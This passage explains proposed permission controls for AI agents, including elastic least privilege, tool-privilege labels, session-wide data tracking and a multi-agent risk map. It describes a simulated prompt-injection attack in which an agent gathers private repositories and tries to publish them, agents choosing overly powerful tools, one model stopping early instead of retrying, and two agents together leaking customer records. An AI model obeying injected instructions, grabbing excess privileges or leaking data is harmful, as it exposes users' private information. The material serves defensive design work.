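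### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues suspect that agents choose badly partly because nothing tells them what a choice costs. They propose "elastic least privilege", in which an agent pays for extra permissions for as long as it holds them. The proposal has five parts:

- The **baseline** is the small set of permissions the agent always has, free of charge.
- The **envelope** is the most it can obtain without its owner changing the policy.
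- The **ceiling** forbids certain operations and combinations at any price.
- A **lease** gives each extra permission an expiry time. In their example, the agent can hold a permission to read for up to 60 minutes and one to write for up to 20.
- The **budget** pays for extra permissions by the minute and refills slowly. If it runs out, the agent goes back to its baseline.

The ceiling's most important rule concerns three things that are dangerous together: text from untrusted sources, private data, and a way to send data out or change something outside. An agent with all three can read a malicious instruction, collect secrets and publish them. The price of permissions therefore rises as the agent gets closer to having all three:

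```
cost per minute = s × (total power of the extra permissions)
s = 1 / (1 − p)
```

Here p is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent would have if its request were granted. Power is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration.

| Parts of the combination | p | Multiplier s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | None, because the system refuses the request |

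Suppose the agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It can already read the repository's public issues, which anyone can write, so it starts with one part of the combination. Permission to read the code counts as 1 × 1.5, or 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to a public repository adds a way to send data out, which raises the multiplier to 3. Reading and writing together count as (1 + 3) × 3, or 12 units a minute.

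If the agent requests permission to read and write for 20 minutes at the start, it uses 240 units of its 600-unit budget. If it reads for six minutes to find the fault, adds permission to write for another six, and then gives up both permissions, it uses 93 units. That total includes a small addition for the second request, because repeated requests also use more of the budget. The second plan is also safer, since the agent can change code for six minutes instead of 20.

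The surcharge matters more in a simulated attack. An injected instruction tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent requests private repositories one at a time, and each request uses more of its budget than the last. It gets eight before the remaining budget is too small for a ninth. It then asks its owner for help, and she sees a single prompt listing 22 more private repositories, although the task was to summarize issues. When the budget runs out, the agent loses access to all eight.

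By then it has held each of them for at least 11 minutes, long enough to copy the code. The budget limits how much private code the agent can reach, but the ceiling prevents the theft because it blocks every attempt to publish. An attacker could also deliberately use up the budget and stop the agent from doing legitimate work.

The full proposal is untested. Parkinson and colleagues chose the prices and times in these examples to illustrate how the scheme would behave. The scheme also requires every route to a resource to go through the system that issues permissions. A forgotten key in a file, like the one at PocketOS, would let an agent bypass the prices and the ceiling.

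### Does it help to show agents the cost?

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) later tested one part of the idea. It reused the 544 scenarios and added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 8/10". Nothing enforced the labels, and the agents had no budget.

The labels reduced early use of powerful tools in every model that had a substantial problem with it. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most. The instruction in the last two rows told the model to prefer the least powerful tool and, if a tool failed, to retry it or try similar ones before using a more powerful one.

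| What the model saw | Used a powerful tool before trying all the weaker ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The first column greatly overstates how well the labels worked. With labels alone, the model typically tried all three weaker tools, got a temporary error from each, and then used a powerful one. Retrying any of the weaker tools would have worked. The labels mostly changed the order in which the model tried the tools, while the instruction more often kept it from using the powerful ones.

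Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem. Without labels or the instruction, it used a powerful tool too early in only 1.5% of scenarios, but it finished 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That is safe, and in some companies it is what the user would want. But as with Noyan's score, the low rate is partly due to the agent doing less of the work.

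Labels are easy to add, so they seem worth having alongside enforced limits. Someone other than the tool's maker would have to write them, because the maker could label a dangerous tool as harmless.

### Information that outlasts the permission

When a permission expires, the agent keeps what it has read. Maya's agent lost access to her calendar at 10:05, but it still had the list of meeting attendees at 10:21, when it received permission to send email. It needed that list to send the notes. If the agent had also read about a medical appointment in the calendar, it could have mentioned it in an email 16 minutes after losing access.

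Every token in that example had the right scope and a short lifetime, but the problem came from their sequence. *CreepScope* (2026), which deals with permissions that remain open after an agent has used them, distinguishes correct authorization at each moment from least privilege over a whole task. A system can authorize an agent correctly at each moment and still let it accumulate private information for hours.

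The elastic proposal addresses this by making the ceiling depend on the access the agent has had earlier as well as the access it has now. In the simulated attack, the agent tries to publish again after losing access to the private repositories. The system still refuses, because the session has contained private data. The record of this lasts until the session ends and the system discards everything the agent has read. Agents that help with the task inherit the record.

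This rule also hinders legitimate work. A programmer may want an agent to read a public request for some code, then move that code from a private repository to a public one. That task combines all three parts, which the rule forbids, so the owner would have to approve an exception, or a trusted program would have to clean the code and pass it to a separate session. The rule also treats all private data alike, so an agent that has read one harmless private file faces the same restriction as one that has read the customer database.

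Starting a new session helps only if nothing carries over from earlier ones. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and others save files that a later session can open. If an agent writes a private detail into its notes on Monday, the detail may still be there on Tuesday without any record of where it came from.

### Harm within the right permissions

An agent can also do damage with permissions that fit its task exactly. For example, a support agent that issues refunds needs access to the refund tool, and no narrower set of tools would work. If a customer's message leads it to refund $4,000 for a $40 order, the agent has still acted within its permissions.

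A check on the values in each call would catch this, but developers may have to add one themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they included controls on which tools an agent could use but no default check on whether a particular call was authorized. For refunds, the rule is simply that the amount can't exceed the order total.

Other values are harder to check. In Progent's example, the final policy allows Slack messages only to the user's own account, but it can't restrict what they say because nobody knows the summary until the agent has written it. An injected instruction could make the agent leave out an urgent message or insert a false one, and the policy would still allow the post. Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't address attacks that change only what an agent writes.

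Expiry does little here either, because issuing a refund or sending a message takes only a second. Parkinson and colleagues concede that their budget limits an agent's access but not the harm it does. They recommend that actions nobody can undo should need approval each time or fall under the ceiling. Requiring approval brings back the prompts, but users might still read them if only a few actions trigger them.

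Agents can also cause harm together even when each has the right permissions for its own task. One might read customer records and write reports to a shared folder, while another reads that folder and emails suppliers. A reviewer who checks each agent separately would find nothing wrong, but together the two could send customer records outside the company. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes that companies map such connections and judge each agent by everything it could cause through the others. The map would also include agents that can't read sensitive data but can approve another agent's request to read it.

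Parisel's method uses only the permissions, so it identifies routes that data could take, whether or not any agent ever uses them. In a company where many agents share folders and send each other messages, the list of routes could be very long. The method lets the company set a threshold for which connections to include, but the company has to use its judgment about where to set it.
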